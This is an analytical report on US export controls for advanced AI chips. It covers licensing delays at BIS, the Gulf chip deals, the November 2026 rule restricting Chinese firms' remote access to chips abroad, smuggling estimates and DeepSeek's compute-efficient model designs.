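Received in 2025: 40,700 × 0.85 ≈ 34,600

Added to the backlog: 34,600 − 30,500 ≈ 4,100

At the 2025 pace, that is about seven weeks of work. A 43-day government shutdown late in the year would account for much of it, but not for applications that had been waiting since spring.

### Too few staff, and a new step at the top

BIS's licensing side was stretched before 2025. GAO's *Export Controls* (2025) found that Export Administration, the unit that handles licences and writes rules, had 217 posts in 2013 and 218 in 2024. Over that period, BIS took on new controls against Russia and China and responsibility for many firearms exports, and its enforcement staff grew by 44 per cent. BIS had made no long-term workforce plan since 2016.

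By April 2026 nearly a fifth of Export Administration's staff had left, according to the Bloomberg investigation, including at least 15 licensing officers and the director responsible for semiconductor licences. A former official had already said in Export Compliance Daily's *US export licensing has almost become stagnant, former official says* (2025) that staff cuts were causing the delays. Congress raised BIS's budget by 23 per cent for 2026, but most of the new money is for enforcement.

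BIS's leaders also added their own review to the process. Several people told Bloomberg that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the agency, insists on being able to review and veto nearly every licence, and that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick often wants to make the final decision. BIS handles more than a hundred licences a day, so spending five minutes on each would take one person more than eight hours. Former officials quoted in CBS News' *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling* also complained of "micromanaging".

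A person familiar with BIS's operations denied the account of Lutnick's role and said that closer control had not caused a backlog. The White House defends that control as an end to "rubberstamping". BIS says that the Biden administration granted more than 2,100 licences for companies on the Entity List, mostly for SMIC and Huawei, and that BIS granted 16 between April and December 2025. A stricter policy explains why BIS refuses more of these applications, but it does not explain why exporters should wait a year for a refusal.

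### Applications that wait for a policy

More licensing officers would not speed up applications that officers have already reviewed. Several companies told CSIS that applications for certain countries, mainly China, appeared to wait at the final approval stage until BIS's leaders gave guidance. The difference between the medians of 210 and 135 days fits that account, but China cases can also raise harder security questions, and the 135-day figure is based on seven companies. Even so, 135 days is a long wait for exporters who mostly sell elsewhere, so the hold on China applications cannot be the whole explanation.

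Guidance has been slow partly because BIS's rules are now part of trade negotiations. In September 2025 the agency extended Entity List restrictions to many subsidiaries of listed companies. China responded with new limits on rare earth exports, and Washington suspended the rule after talks between Trump and Xi Jinping. Timura and Toussaint (2026), in *Opportunities Amid The Challenges Of Trump's BIS Shake-Up*, describe this as bargaining with export controls. An official who approves a licence during such talks may give away something the White House wants to trade.

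The war with Iran added to the delay. From late February 2026, it distracted senior officials from technology exports, according to the Bloomberg investigation. It also postponed a Trump-Xi summit at which chips were on the agenda.

### Vetting or bargaining in the Gulf?

Vetting does not explain the date of G42's approval well, although the company's past work with Chinese companies did raise security concerns. The Commerce Department authorised chips for G42 and Humain on the same day, hours after a US-Saudi investment forum in Washington, even though the two companies are in different countries and have different histories. In its statement, the department said BIS "is engaging with the companies" on the security requirements, so officials were still working out the details when they approved the sales.

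The timing suggests that diplomacy was the main reason the wait ended in November. The UAE's October licences had also followed a promise of reciprocal investment. The next wait, from authorisation to delivery, seems to have been due more to security work. G42 built monitoring to American specifications into its data centres in February 2026, and the first chips to reach the UAE under the new deal arrived by early May. The war and ordinary delivery schedules may also have contributed to this wait, but published sources do not show how much each factor mattered.

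A first deal can take longer because officials have to invent its terms. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia* (2026) treats the November approvals as a precedent for later AI agreements. Qatar waited another year, so the precedent did not obviously speed up its approval.

### The arithmetic of a six-month delay

Suppose a buyer has a finished data centre, and Washington holds back 35,000 chips for six months. The buyer forgoes:

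35,000 chips × 0.5 years = 17,500 chip-years

A chip-year is the work one chip does in a year. A delay in approval need not reduce the world's total chip-years. AI chips are scarce, so Nvidia can sell the 35,000 chips to someone else in the meantime, perhaps an American cloud company, and fill the Gulf order from later production. Nvidia still gets paid, the other customer gets its chips sooner, and the Gulf buyer pays for an idle building.

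If the chips already exist and nobody may use them, everyone loses the computing. If 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong in November 2026, as Reuters' sources said, each month of waiting wasted 50,000 chip-years of computing, almost three times the loss in the example. In that case Beijing was holding them up. Chips made for one market can also be hard to sell elsewhere, as Nvidia found when Washington stopped sales of the H20.

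A late chip does the same amount of arithmetic as a punctual one, but its owner's competitors have more by then. With the computing power of chips sold doubling about every nine months, on Epoch AI's estimate, a batch that arrives *d* months late makes up a smaller share of new supply:

share after the delay = 2^(−d/9) × original share

For a six-month delay, the factor is 0.63, so the 35,000 late chips count for as much, relative to everyone else's purchases, as about 22,000 delivered on time. For a one-year delay, the factor is 0.40.

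The buyer does not recover this loss by running the chips until a later date. If each chip works for five years whenever it arrives, a six-month delay means it starts and stops working six months later. As long as the world's installed computing power keeps doubling every nine months, the chips' share of it is 37 per cent lower throughout than it would have been without the delay. A company trying to train a leading model would mind this, but one renting out basic computing might not mind very much, since its customers pay for the work done.

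Buyers can recover some of the loss from a delay by switching to newer chips. Qatar can do this because its limit is on the number of chips, and G42 can because BIS's July 2026 rule lets it buy them without individual licences. Humain has less to gain because its authorisation is for the "equivalent" of 35,000 GB300s, so faster chips would presumably use up the allowance sooner.

### Who pays outside the Gulf

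Nvidia can usually find another customer, but many exporters cannot. In the CSIS survey, 54 per cent of companies said they had lost business because of licensing delays. Others paid to store goods they could not ship, and 12 per cent paid penalties for late delivery. Three-quarters of the companies that gave a figure had more than $10 million in exports held up.

Delays probably hurt small companies more than the survey shows, since 94 per cent of its respondents were large. Several firms had hired lawyers with personal connections at BIS just to learn the status of an application. Bloomberg's sources said that Kessler told companies to call him to get a licence approved. A large chipmaker can do that more easily than a small supplier of laboratory equipment.

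### Power and buildings

A chip can't be used until it has arrived and its data centre is ready. Approving the export licence faster therefore saves no time if the data centre will be finished after the chip arrives anyway.

Humain seems to be in this position. Arab News' *Saudi Arabia’s Humain to launch data centers with US chips* (2025) reported in August 2025 that the company planned to open sites in Riyadh and Dammam in the second quarter of 2026, each with up to 100 megawatts at first. MENA Startup Digest's *HUMAIN Launches NVIDIA Blackwell AI Cloud in Saudi Arabia* reports that it now expects to have about 35 megawatts operating by mid-2027. Humain's plans imply 3.1 kilowatts per chip, so 35 megawatts would power around 11,000 chips, less than a third of the number it is already allowed to buy.

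The first 200 megawatts of data-centre capacity in Abu Dhabi could run about 65,000 chips, more than G42's November 2025 authorisation allowed. But the buildings were not in service in December 2026, seven months after the first delivery to the UAE. An earlier licence would have made little difference at that site, although G42 could have used chips in its other data centres. Slow approvals may also have delayed construction, because investors are reluctant to fund a data centre that might not get chips.

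Power becomes a harder limit as the campus grows. *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026) reports that at full size it could use a quarter as much electricity as the UAE uses now. The war has also changed the design. *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026) cites a Reuters report that the UAE is replacing the single site with a network of smaller, hardened ones, which will need more separate connections to power and data networks.

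A shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) affects licensed and unlicensed buyers alike. A faster licence can then move one buyer ahead of another, but it does not increase the world's supply of chips.

### Local opposition in the United States

American data centres don't need export licences, but they need local permits, and residents increasingly oppose the projects. On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres, by CNBC's count, and nearly all went against the industry, Political Wire reported in *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Community opposition has become a bottleneck by blocking permits, according to an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, *Trump says he plans to penalize companies that build data centers* (2026). Technology companies have responded by offering communities more money and asking for fewer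 tax breaks.

A six-month licence delay is hard to compare directly with a rejected site, because the delay moves chips from one buyer to another, while the rejection removes a place to run them and the developer has to start again elsewhere. The two can also combine, since chips withheld from the Gulf are put to use at once only if another customer has a powered building for them. If American towns refuse enough data centres, some of the chips diverted to American companies will sit in storage, and some of the 17,500 chip-years in the example will be lost.

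This gives American companies a reason to build in the Gulf, where governments want the data centres and can provide land and power quickly. Trump has threatened to make that more expensive. At a news conference on 20 November 2026 he said, "We're not going to allow companies to build data centers in other countries", then said that they could, but would face "a tremendous tax" (Rainey, 2026, *Trump Defends Data Centers, Threatens to Tax Companies That Build Them*). He gave no details and had not yet discussed the idea with his staff. He also urged American communities to accept data centres and make the developers pay to build there.

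Three days later the Commerce Department agreed to authorise up to 200,000 chips for data centres that American companies run in Qatar. The administration was promoting the kind of project the president had just threatened to tax. A new tax would normally need an act of Congress, where Democrats won control in November.

For now, the threat of a tax can slow construction only by making companies hesitate. A company deciding whether to spend billions on a site in Doha has to allow for a tax of unknown size. If the tax became law, it could slow construction worldwide by pushing American companies back towards the parts of the US where permits are hardest to get.

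The threatened tax could also weaken American control over the chips. It was aimed at American companies, so a centre owned by G42 or Humain might escape it. *Trump's threat on AI data centres could be an opportunity* (Essaid, 2026) suggests that uncertainty over US policy could give Gulf technology companies an edge. That would work against the Qatari deal, which reserves most of the chips for American operators.

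### When delay helps Washington and when it helps a rival

Delay is useful to Washington when the buyer has no other supplier and knows what it must do to end the wait. G42 had no other source for chips on the scale it wanted, so it accepted American monitoring, and the UAE promised investment. A buyer that expects approval whatever it does has less reason to make such concessions.

Washington has this leverage because it can refuse a licence, and deciding slowly does not necessarily add to it. BIS authorised G42's purchase in November 2025 while the security requirements were still under discussion, and G42 installed the monitoring afterwards because it wanted those chips and later ones. A quick conditional approval might have secured the same terms in June. Waiting is easier to justify if G42 made concessions by November that it had refused in May, but neither government has published the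 negotiating record that would show whether it did.

A rival gains when it can supply the product while the American company waits. *America's China Licensing Regime Now Helps Beijing* (2026), an opinion article in Foreign Policy in Focus, reports that 82 per cent of affected firms in the US-China Business Council survey said a Chinese or other non-American supplier was ready to take the order. Those firms sell many kinds of goods, most of them already available in China. The figure is weak evidence about the most advanced AI chips, which Chinese suppliers cannot match. It therefore gives little support to critics who cite it against slow approvals in the Gulf, because those approvals concern a product that is very hard to replace.

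Even for ordinary goods, the orders American suppliers lose do not always go to Chinese companies. When CSIS asked which countries' companies made comparable products, 65 per cent of respondents named China, 52 per cent the European Union and 39 per cent Japan. If an order moves from a Texan supplier to a Dutch one, the United States loses jobs with little benefit to China.

Some of the damage from delays takes longer to show. A fifth of the companies in the CSIS survey were restructuring their business to avoid certain controlled product categories, and several said customers now look for suppliers outside the reach of US licensing. A Gulf government that cannot buy from Huawei today may, because of past delays, turn to it once it has chips to spare. Hancock reports that Gulf governments already worry the turmoil at Nvidia will make Washington more reluctant to approve exports, and members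 of Congress are trying to add chip controls to the annual defence bill.

Better records would show which kind of delay is more common. BIS could publish how long undecided applications have been waiting, by destination and type of product. Long waits for risky buyers and short ones for routine sales would suggest real vetting, while long waits for everyone would suggest a staff shortage. Data on what happened to delayed orders would also help. If buyers mostly waited and accepted stricter terms, the delay probably helped Washington. If they cancelled and bought from Chinese companies, it helped a rival. If they got the same terms as buyers who were approved quickly, the delay served no purpose.

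## Can Chinese companies still rent American chips abroad?

Chinese companies can still rent American AI chips in foreign data centres. Since 19 November 2026, however, suppliers have needed a US licence to provide chips to a data centre that will give Chinese companies more than a modest amount of computing power. Before then there was no general limit, so a company in Beijing could use thousands of chips in Malaysia that would have needed a licence to be shipped to it in China.

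### Why renting was allowed

BIS wrote its controls for goods, software and technical knowledge that cross a border. When a customer rents computing capacity over a network, data and results travel but the machine stays where it is. BIS advised in January 2009 that providing this capacity was not subject to the controls and confirmed this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. BIS did not change this position when it restricted AI chips in 2022.

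The exemption for renting became more valuable as BIS made it harder for Chinese companies to own chips abroad. In guidance on 31 May 2026, BIS confirmed that its 2023 licence requirement for Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries still applied. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore therefore needed a licence to buy even one H200, but not to rent 10,000 of them from a Singaporean company.

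BIS said the May guidance did not require genuine operators of existing data centres that followed its regulations to stop using, storing or servicing their chips, at least until further notice.

### How much computing power is involved

BIS did not say how much computing power Chinese companies were renting when it announced the November rule, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad* (2026). Rhodium Group's projection for 2027 gives a rough idea. In it, the American advantage in compute doubles if Washington cracks down on smuggling and remote access and withdraws its H200 licences. If the American total stays the same, the Chinese total must halve. Smuggled chips, rented chips and licensed H200s would therefore provide about half the compute that Rhodium expects Chinese companies to have, though the projected ratio does not separate the three.

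Nvidia's rules suggest that some foreign cloud companies depended heavily on Chinese customers. *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that in early November 2026, before the BIS rule, Nvidia told them to earn at least 51 per cent of their revenue outside China. One reaction in the article was "It will definitely hurt business". The requirement could only hurt a company that earned, or hoped to earn, about half or more of its revenue from Chinese customers.

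The research firm SemiAnalysis has since counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled because of the BIS rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a summary of the firm's work. If that figure refers to rental contracts, and a chip rents for $3 an hour, a year's use of one chip costs about $26,000:

$12.58 billion ÷ $26,000 ≈ 480,000 chip-years

That would be as much computing as 120,000 chips do in four years. The price is an assumption, and some of the total may be spending on buildings and equipment.

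Diversion, unlike renting, was illegal before November 2026 and still is. Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled into China through 2025. *No Red Flags*, a SemiAnalysis article (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), puts the total at more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips. At 3.1 kilowatts a chip, the rate in Humain's plans, 1.5 gigawatts would run about 480,000 of Nvidia's newer chips. It would run perhaps a million H100s, which need less power each, so the two estimates are similar.

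SemiAnalysis uses both private sources and public trade statistics. China records server imports from Taiwan worth 75 times the server exports that Taiwan records to China. Much of that gap would exist without any smuggling, because China lists the country where a server was made and Taiwan lists the country it ships the server to. Prices are better evidence, because servers in the Indonesian and Malaysian trade figures average $350,000 to $450,000 each, far more than an ordinary server costs. Nanos and colleagues conclude that at least $11 billion of AI servers reached China this way in 2026.

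At $400,000 per eight-chip server, $11 billion would buy about 220,000 chips. The authors call the smuggling "undeniable", and the prices do make it hard to explain these imports as ordinary servers. But customs records do not identify the chips inside a server or show whether its seller had a licence, so the $11 billion figure is much less certain than the conclusion that smuggling took place.

| Estimate | What it covers | Amount |
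|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chips smuggled into China through 2025 | 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents |
| Nanos and colleagues | Restricted Nvidia chips that reached China | More than 1.5 gigawatts |
| Nanos and colleagues | Servers visible in 2026 trade statistics | At least $11 billion |
| AIAIAI.FYI | Cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule | $12.58 billion |

### The 12 million limit

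Under the November rule, BIS controls chips according to what the recipient will do with them. The rule does not classify renting as an export. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the text of the rule, requires a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced AI chips when the supplier has "knowledge" that they will go into a data centre that provides a "significant volume" of computing power to certain companies. These are companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China.

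In BIS's regulations, "knowledge" includes being aware that something is highly probable, and officials can infer knowledge if a company deliberately ignores the evidence. A supplier therefore can't avoid the requirement by not asking about its customers. BIS expects suppliers and data centres to look into who owns their customers, directly and indirectly.

A volume is significant if it exceeds 12 million units of aggregate total processing performance (TPP), BIS's measure of a chip's power added up over all the chips involved. The number of chips allowed depends on the model:

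H200: 12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

B200 (Blackwell): 12,000,000 ÷ 36,000 ≈ 330 chips

GB300 (newer Blackwell): 12,000,000 ÷ 60,000 = 200 chips

Two hundred GB300s would fill fewer than three of Nvidia's standard 72-chip racks. BIS set the limit in processing power, so the number of chips allowed will fall as chips get faster.

The limit is far too low for training a leading model. At a third of full speed, 760 H200s would need about twelve years for a run of 10^26 operations, compared with about eleven months for 10,000 H200s. The 760 chips would still be enough for experiments, training smaller models and serving a modest number of users.

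The BIS rule is also much stricter than Nvidia's 51 per cent requirement. A cloud company with 10,000 H200s could meet Nvidia's requirement while earning nearly half its revenue from Chinese customers. Under the BIS rule, the same company can give those customers only about 7.6 per cent of its computing power without a licence, and a company with 100,000 chips at one site can give them less than 1 per cent.

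An operator cannot avoid the limit by dividing work among "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a unified whole. The firm advises companies with several sites to consider keeping computing for Chinese customers separate. Otherwise, an operator that does a little business with Chinese customers in each of five countries might have to count it all together towards the limit.

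A foreign-made product can normally fall outside the export rules if American parts make up only a small share of its value, and many foreign manufacturers rely on this exception. BIS's new control also removes the exception for suppliers who know of a forbidden use, even if the American chip is a minor part of a larger system.

The rule exempts "commercial recommender systems", such as those that choose products for online shoppers or videos for social media users, because BIS does not consider them the same national security threat. This protects a major use of AI chips at companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance. But the same chips can train a language model, so an operator has to know what its customer is running as well as who the customer is.

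Anyone who wants to exceed the limit can apply for a licence, and BIS reviews each application case by case, so the published policy does not ban large rentals to Chinese companies. BIS has not yet shown how many applications it will approve.

### Data centres that already have Chinese customers

If a data centre starts supplying Chinese companies above the limit after its chips arrive, its owner or operator must get a licence, even if neither was involved in the original sale.

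Data centres that were already above the limit when BIS published the rule have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Those that carry on without one "face future export restrictions". This threat is serious for companies that need more American chips to expand, but weaker for those that already have all the chips they want. However, BIS can also put companies on the Entity List.

Operators that want to comply may not get a decision before the deadline. BIS took an average of 62 days per application in 2025, so at that pace an operator would have to apply by 17 December. Exporters without China as a main market reported a median wait of 135 days to CSIS. With that wait, the operator would have had to apply by 5 October, six weeks before the rule existed. The wait could be even longer, because these applications concern Chinese customers and CSIS found longer waits for exporters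 that mainly sell to China.

Operators may also have to defend what they did before November. According to Morrison Foerster, the rule contains "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier data centres that served Chinese companies remotely. A company that relied on the opinions of 2009 and 2014 has a good argument that it was allowed to rent out its chips, but it may have to make that argument to the agency that decides whether it can buy more chips.

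### New licences for five countries

Suppliers now also need a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whether or not the buyer has Chinese customers. BIS says these countries present a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The Commerce Secretary can add others after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser.

Suppliers to US-headquartered companies are exempt from the five-country requirement but must report their shipments every month, according to Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*. The exemption covers only that requirement, so if an American cloud company in Malaysia supplies Chinese customers above the 12 million limit, its chips still need a licence.

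The exemption gives American cloud companies a large advantage over local ones. An American company building a data centre in Johor can have its chips shipped as soon as it orders them, while a Malaysian company has to wait for BIS approval, even if all its customers are Malaysian banks. BIS would say that it can more easily obtain records from an American company and punish it. But the reporting requirement lets BIS monitor shipments without delaying them, and BIS did not offer this option to local companies with clean records.

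The rule also affects companies in these countries that design their own chips. BIS presumes that certain advanced chips are controlled AI chips unless the factory that makes or packages them can show otherwise. It now allows fewer ways to overcome that presumption when the designer is in a country that needs a licence for AI chips. A Singaporean company that designs an advanced processor for a purpose other than AI may find it harder to get a foreign factory to make it.

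BIS said it would watch for countries that tolerate evasion. It may restrict imports from them, require more licences, lower their status in the export control system, or add the people and companies involved to the Entity List. Threatening import restrictions extends the dispute from chip supplies to the rest of a country's trade with the United States.

### Nvidia stops shipments to South-East Asia

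Nvidia went further than the rule required. On 26 November the Financial Times reported that Nvidia had told manufacturers to stop shipping servers with its chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. Dell and Supermicro, which build such servers, told buyers there that Nvidia would not let their orders ship, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia halts server shipments to four South-east Asian countries, including Singapore* (2026). Three people familiar with the matter did not know whether the halt would continue after Nvidia and its partners set up their compliance checks. The report did not list Brazil among the affected countries.

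The rule allowed some of these shipments. BIS allowed servers already in transit when the rule took effect to arrive by 21 December, under certain conditions, and US-headquartered buyers need no licence. If the halt also covers these shipments, Nvidia's caution is stopping sales that the US government chose to permit. Nvidia had reason to be cautious, since Congress was about to question its chief executive about chips reaching China.

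The effects spread quickly to companies that finance and run data centres. Nanos and colleagues report that banks have put loans for related projects on hold and that operators with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their Nvidia chips. Since AI chips are scarce, the operators should find buyers, and the computing power will then go to other customers. Chinese companies will lose most of the computing power they rented, but the worldwide supply will fall only until the chips are back in use.

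### The Megaspeed investigation

Megaspeed International, a Singapore company that rents out computing power, is the best-known case of suspected diversion. It serves Chinese companies from data centres in South-East Asia, including Malaysia, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). Its former executive Alice Huang reportedly helped arrange $12 billion of deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia, according to Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026).

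American officials took more than a year to act on their suspicions. The Commerce Department opened its investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its records of sales to Megaspeed in May 2025. The following month Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. That month Commerce agents also inspected the company's sites with Singaporean police and interviewed Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation. In November 2026 the two departments promised to pursue "any criminal conduct that may have occurred", so they had not yet established that a crime had taken place.

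*U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) reports that Megaspeed is suspected of selling remote access to Chinese companies and of moving restricted chips to China without a licence. BIS's earlier opinions permitted selling remote access, but moving the chips without a licence was already illegal. The November rule would therefore have limited remote access sales but added little to the existing ban on unlicensed shipments.

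Singapore's government has confirmed that it investigated Megaspeed over possible false declarations about servers exported through Singapore to Malaysia. Both governments had taken some action before the American rule. Singapore charged three men with fraud over server shipments in February 2025, and Malaysia began requiring permits that July for exports of high-performance American AI chips. Trade figures for 2026 suggest that these measures did not stop the flow of chips.

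### Washington divided, Beijing with a choice

BIS said in its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed BIS to issue it. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS."

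Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said the week before that the Commerce Department was late to restrict Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed. President Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China, and said he understood both sides. The Commerce Department had been working on a remote-access rule that could help it answer such criticism, according to The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule*. If the Treasury did write the final version, the agency that has to enforce the rule had less say than usual in whether the rule was enforceable.

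Republicans who favour tight controls welcomed the rule. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, said in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) that the rule showed America was serious about closing loopholes "China has been exploiting for years". The House has also passed a bill that would extend export controls to remote access itself.

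The November rule came out on the day Trump left for Asia, where he expected to meet Xi Jinping for the third time that year. Like BIS's suspended rule on the subsidiaries of blacklisted companies, it could become part of trade bargaining, so data-centre operators have a reason to wait before dropping Chinese customers for good.

Beijing can also replace some of the lost computing power by admitting the H200s that Reuters' sources said were waiting in Hong Kong. Keeping them out hurt Chinese companies less when they could rent similar chips in Malaysia. SemiAnalysis expects Chinese developers to move training to China and run finished models abroad, according to AIAIAI.FYI. That would work under the 12 million limit, because a company can serve users from many small groups of chips but needs thousands working together to train a leading model. It would also increase demand inside China for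 chips used in training, the task at which Huawei's products are weakest.

### Does the rule close a real gap?

The limit on renting closes a gap. It made little sense to require a licence to sell one chip to a Chinese subsidiary in Singapore but not to rent it 10,000. The limit also depends on who owns the customer, regardless of where the data centre is, so it does not single out any host country. Under this part of the rule, a Malaysian company with no large Chinese customers loses only the time it spends on checks.

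Renting left Washington with some control, because a rented chip stays outside China and its operator can cut off the customer. A smuggled chip keeps working whatever Washington decides. Some of the Chinese demand that data centres can no longer meet will go to smugglers. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reports that even before the rule, black-market sellers were asking $2.8 million for a rack of Nvidia's B300 chips. The rule will therefore reduce China's computing power by less than the amount its companies used to rent, unless BIS also gets better at catching diversion. Congress has given BIS more money for enforcement, but the Megaspeed investigation is already in its third year.

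The limit also does not cover data centres in the United States, because a chip that stays in the country is not an export. Nanos and colleagues note that Chinese companies may legally build data centres there and use them from abroad. The risk is smaller because American authorities could inspect or close such a site far more easily than one in Malaysia, but it is odd to restrict a Chinese company's access to chips in Malaysia and not in the United States.

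The case for the five-country requirement is weaker because BIS has published little evidence for it. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) objects that the rule gives no country-by-country account of the risk and does not show that new licences would work better than enforcing existing controls. The Megaspeed case and the trade figures support concern about Singapore, Malaysia and Indonesia, but neither offers comparable evidence about Thailand or Brazil. Nanos and colleagues believe the largest source of diverted chips is the United States itself, which a licence requirement for Malaysia does not address.

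The choice of countries also looks inconsistent beside the Gulf deals. BIS lets G42 buy chips without a licence, despite an intelligence assessment that G42 once passed technology to Huawei, while a Singaporean bank with no such history needs one. G42 accepted American monitoring in return, but BIS has not offered companies in the five countries a similar deal. How much the requirement hurts them now depends mostly on how quickly BIS handles routine applications. If a local operator with no Chinese customers gets its chips in a few weeks, the requirement will be a nuisance, but if it waits the 135 days that CSIS found, it will lose business to American cloud companies that do not have to apply.

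## Can efficient models make up for fewer chips?

Chinese companies that cannot buy or rent enough chips can try to get more out of each one, and several have become very good at it. A compute-efficient model reaches a given level of ability with less computing power in training, inference or both. But American companies can use most of the same methods on far more hardware.

### How the techniques work

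Language models process text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. In a "dense" model, every weight takes part in the calculation for every token. A mixture-of-experts model has many small networks, or experts, in each layer and uses only a few of them at a time:

1. A router scores every expert for the token in hand.
2. The few experts with the highest scores process the token, and the rest do nothing.
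3. The layer adds up their results, giving more weight to the experts with higher scores.

The model described in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token. A router sends each token to a few of the model's subnetworks, called experts. The experts sit on different chips, so if the router sends too many tokens to one expert, the other chips have to wait. DeepSeek's training software prevents this by slightly lowering the routing scores of overloaded experts and raising those of underused ones. Moving tokens between chips also takes time, especially over the slower links of the H800s that DeepSeek used, so DeepSeek arranged the work to keep the chips calculating while data travels.

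A mixture-of-experts model saves arithmetic but not memory, because any expert may be needed for the next token. At 8 bits per parameter, DeepSeek-V3 takes up 671 gigabytes, so at least five H200s are needed just to hold its parameters.

Long texts take a lot of computation and memory for a different reason. To produce each new token, a model compares it with the earlier ones, a process called attention. The software keeps a record of every earlier token in fast memory to avoid processing it again. This record, the key-value (KV) cache, grows with the length of the text, and so does the computation for each new token.

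DeepSeek's newer models reduce both the arithmetic and the cache needed for each new token. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a model in which some layers use compressed sparse attention, which merges the cached records of several neighbouring tokens into one. A quick scoring step then picks the merged records most relevant to the new token, and the model does the full calculation only on those and on the most recent tokens. Other layers compress the records far more heavily and use all of them. With a million tokens of text, V4-Pro needs 27 per cent of the arithmetic per token and 10 per cent of the cache that its predecessor, V3.2, needed.

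Low-precision arithmetic uses fewer binary digits for each number. Going from 16 bits to 8 halves the memory needed to store each number and roughly doubles the speed of a chip such as the H200, but makes rounding errors larger. DeepSeek trained V3 partly in 8-bit numbers and kept longer formats for the steps most sensitive to rounding. For V4, it stored most of the experts' weights in 4 bits. This saves memory, but DeepSeek says current chips multiply a 4-bit number by an 8-bit number no faster than they multiply two 8-bit numbers.

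Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher. A developer sends the teacher many questions and trains the student to reproduce its answers. This can take much less computing power than training the student by trial and error to find good answers. A developer that owns both models can also compare the probabilities they assign to each possible next token. DeepSeek does this by training separate models that specialise in subjects such as mathematics and coding, then using them as teachers for a single general model.

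### What DeepSeek-V3 cost

DeepSeek-V3 came out in December 2024 and became the best-known example of a cheap Chinese model. A common rule puts the arithmetic of a training run at six operations per active parameter per token, two to process the token and four to work out how to adjust the weights. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, so:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations

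That is about a thirtieth of the 10^26 operations in the earlier example of a very large run. A dense model with 671 billion parameters would have needed 18 times as many operations on the same data, although it would probably have been better.

DeepSeek reported using 2.788 million H800 chip-hours to train V3, nearly all of them for the main training run, which took less than two months on 2,048 chips. At an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, the total cost came to $5.576 million. The report's numbers are consistent with each other: they imply that each chip ran at about a third of its full 16-bit speed, which is normal. SemiAnalysis puts V3 within two points of OpenAI's GPT-4o on a composite of four tests.

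The $5.6 million covers only the final training of V3. DeepSeek says it excludes earlier research and experiments on designs, methods and data. It also excludes staff, and presumably the training of R1, the reasoning model that DeepSeek used as a teacher for V3. It doesn't include buying the chips either. At $30,000 each, 2,048 chips would cost about $61 million. The $5.6 million is a fair figure for one successful run by a company that already has the chips and the expertise, but a new competitor would have to spend far more.

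### The models of 2026

DeepSeek has since used its savings to train larger models on more data. Applying the same rule to its newer models gives the following estimates, in which the V4.1 figure counts all 16 billion parameters for every token:

| Model | Total parameters | Active per token | Training tokens | Training operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 |
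| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 284 billion | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10^24 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10^24 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 552 billion | 8 to 16 billion | 45 trillion | 4.3 × 10^24 |

Training V4-Pro took about three times as much computation as training V3. Running at a third of full speed, 10,000 H200s could train it in five weeks. ByteDance and Tencent each had about that many H200s by August 2026, so each had enough chips to train a model of this size.

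The newest model in the table is the most interesting for a company short of memory. In *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), DeepSeek reports that the model's base version, before the final stages of training, about equals V4-Pro's in knowledge, reasoning and coding. By the estimate above, its training took less than half the arithmetic. The model reads input mostly with half of its layers, so it uses only 8 billion parameters for each token it reads and 16 billion for each it writes. Several layers also share one cache, which DeepSeek stores in 4-bit numbers. The part of the cache that has to stay in fast memory takes 890 bytes per token, a quarter as much as in V4-Flash. For a million tokens, that is 0.9 gigabytes, compared with 389 for DeepSeek's first model.

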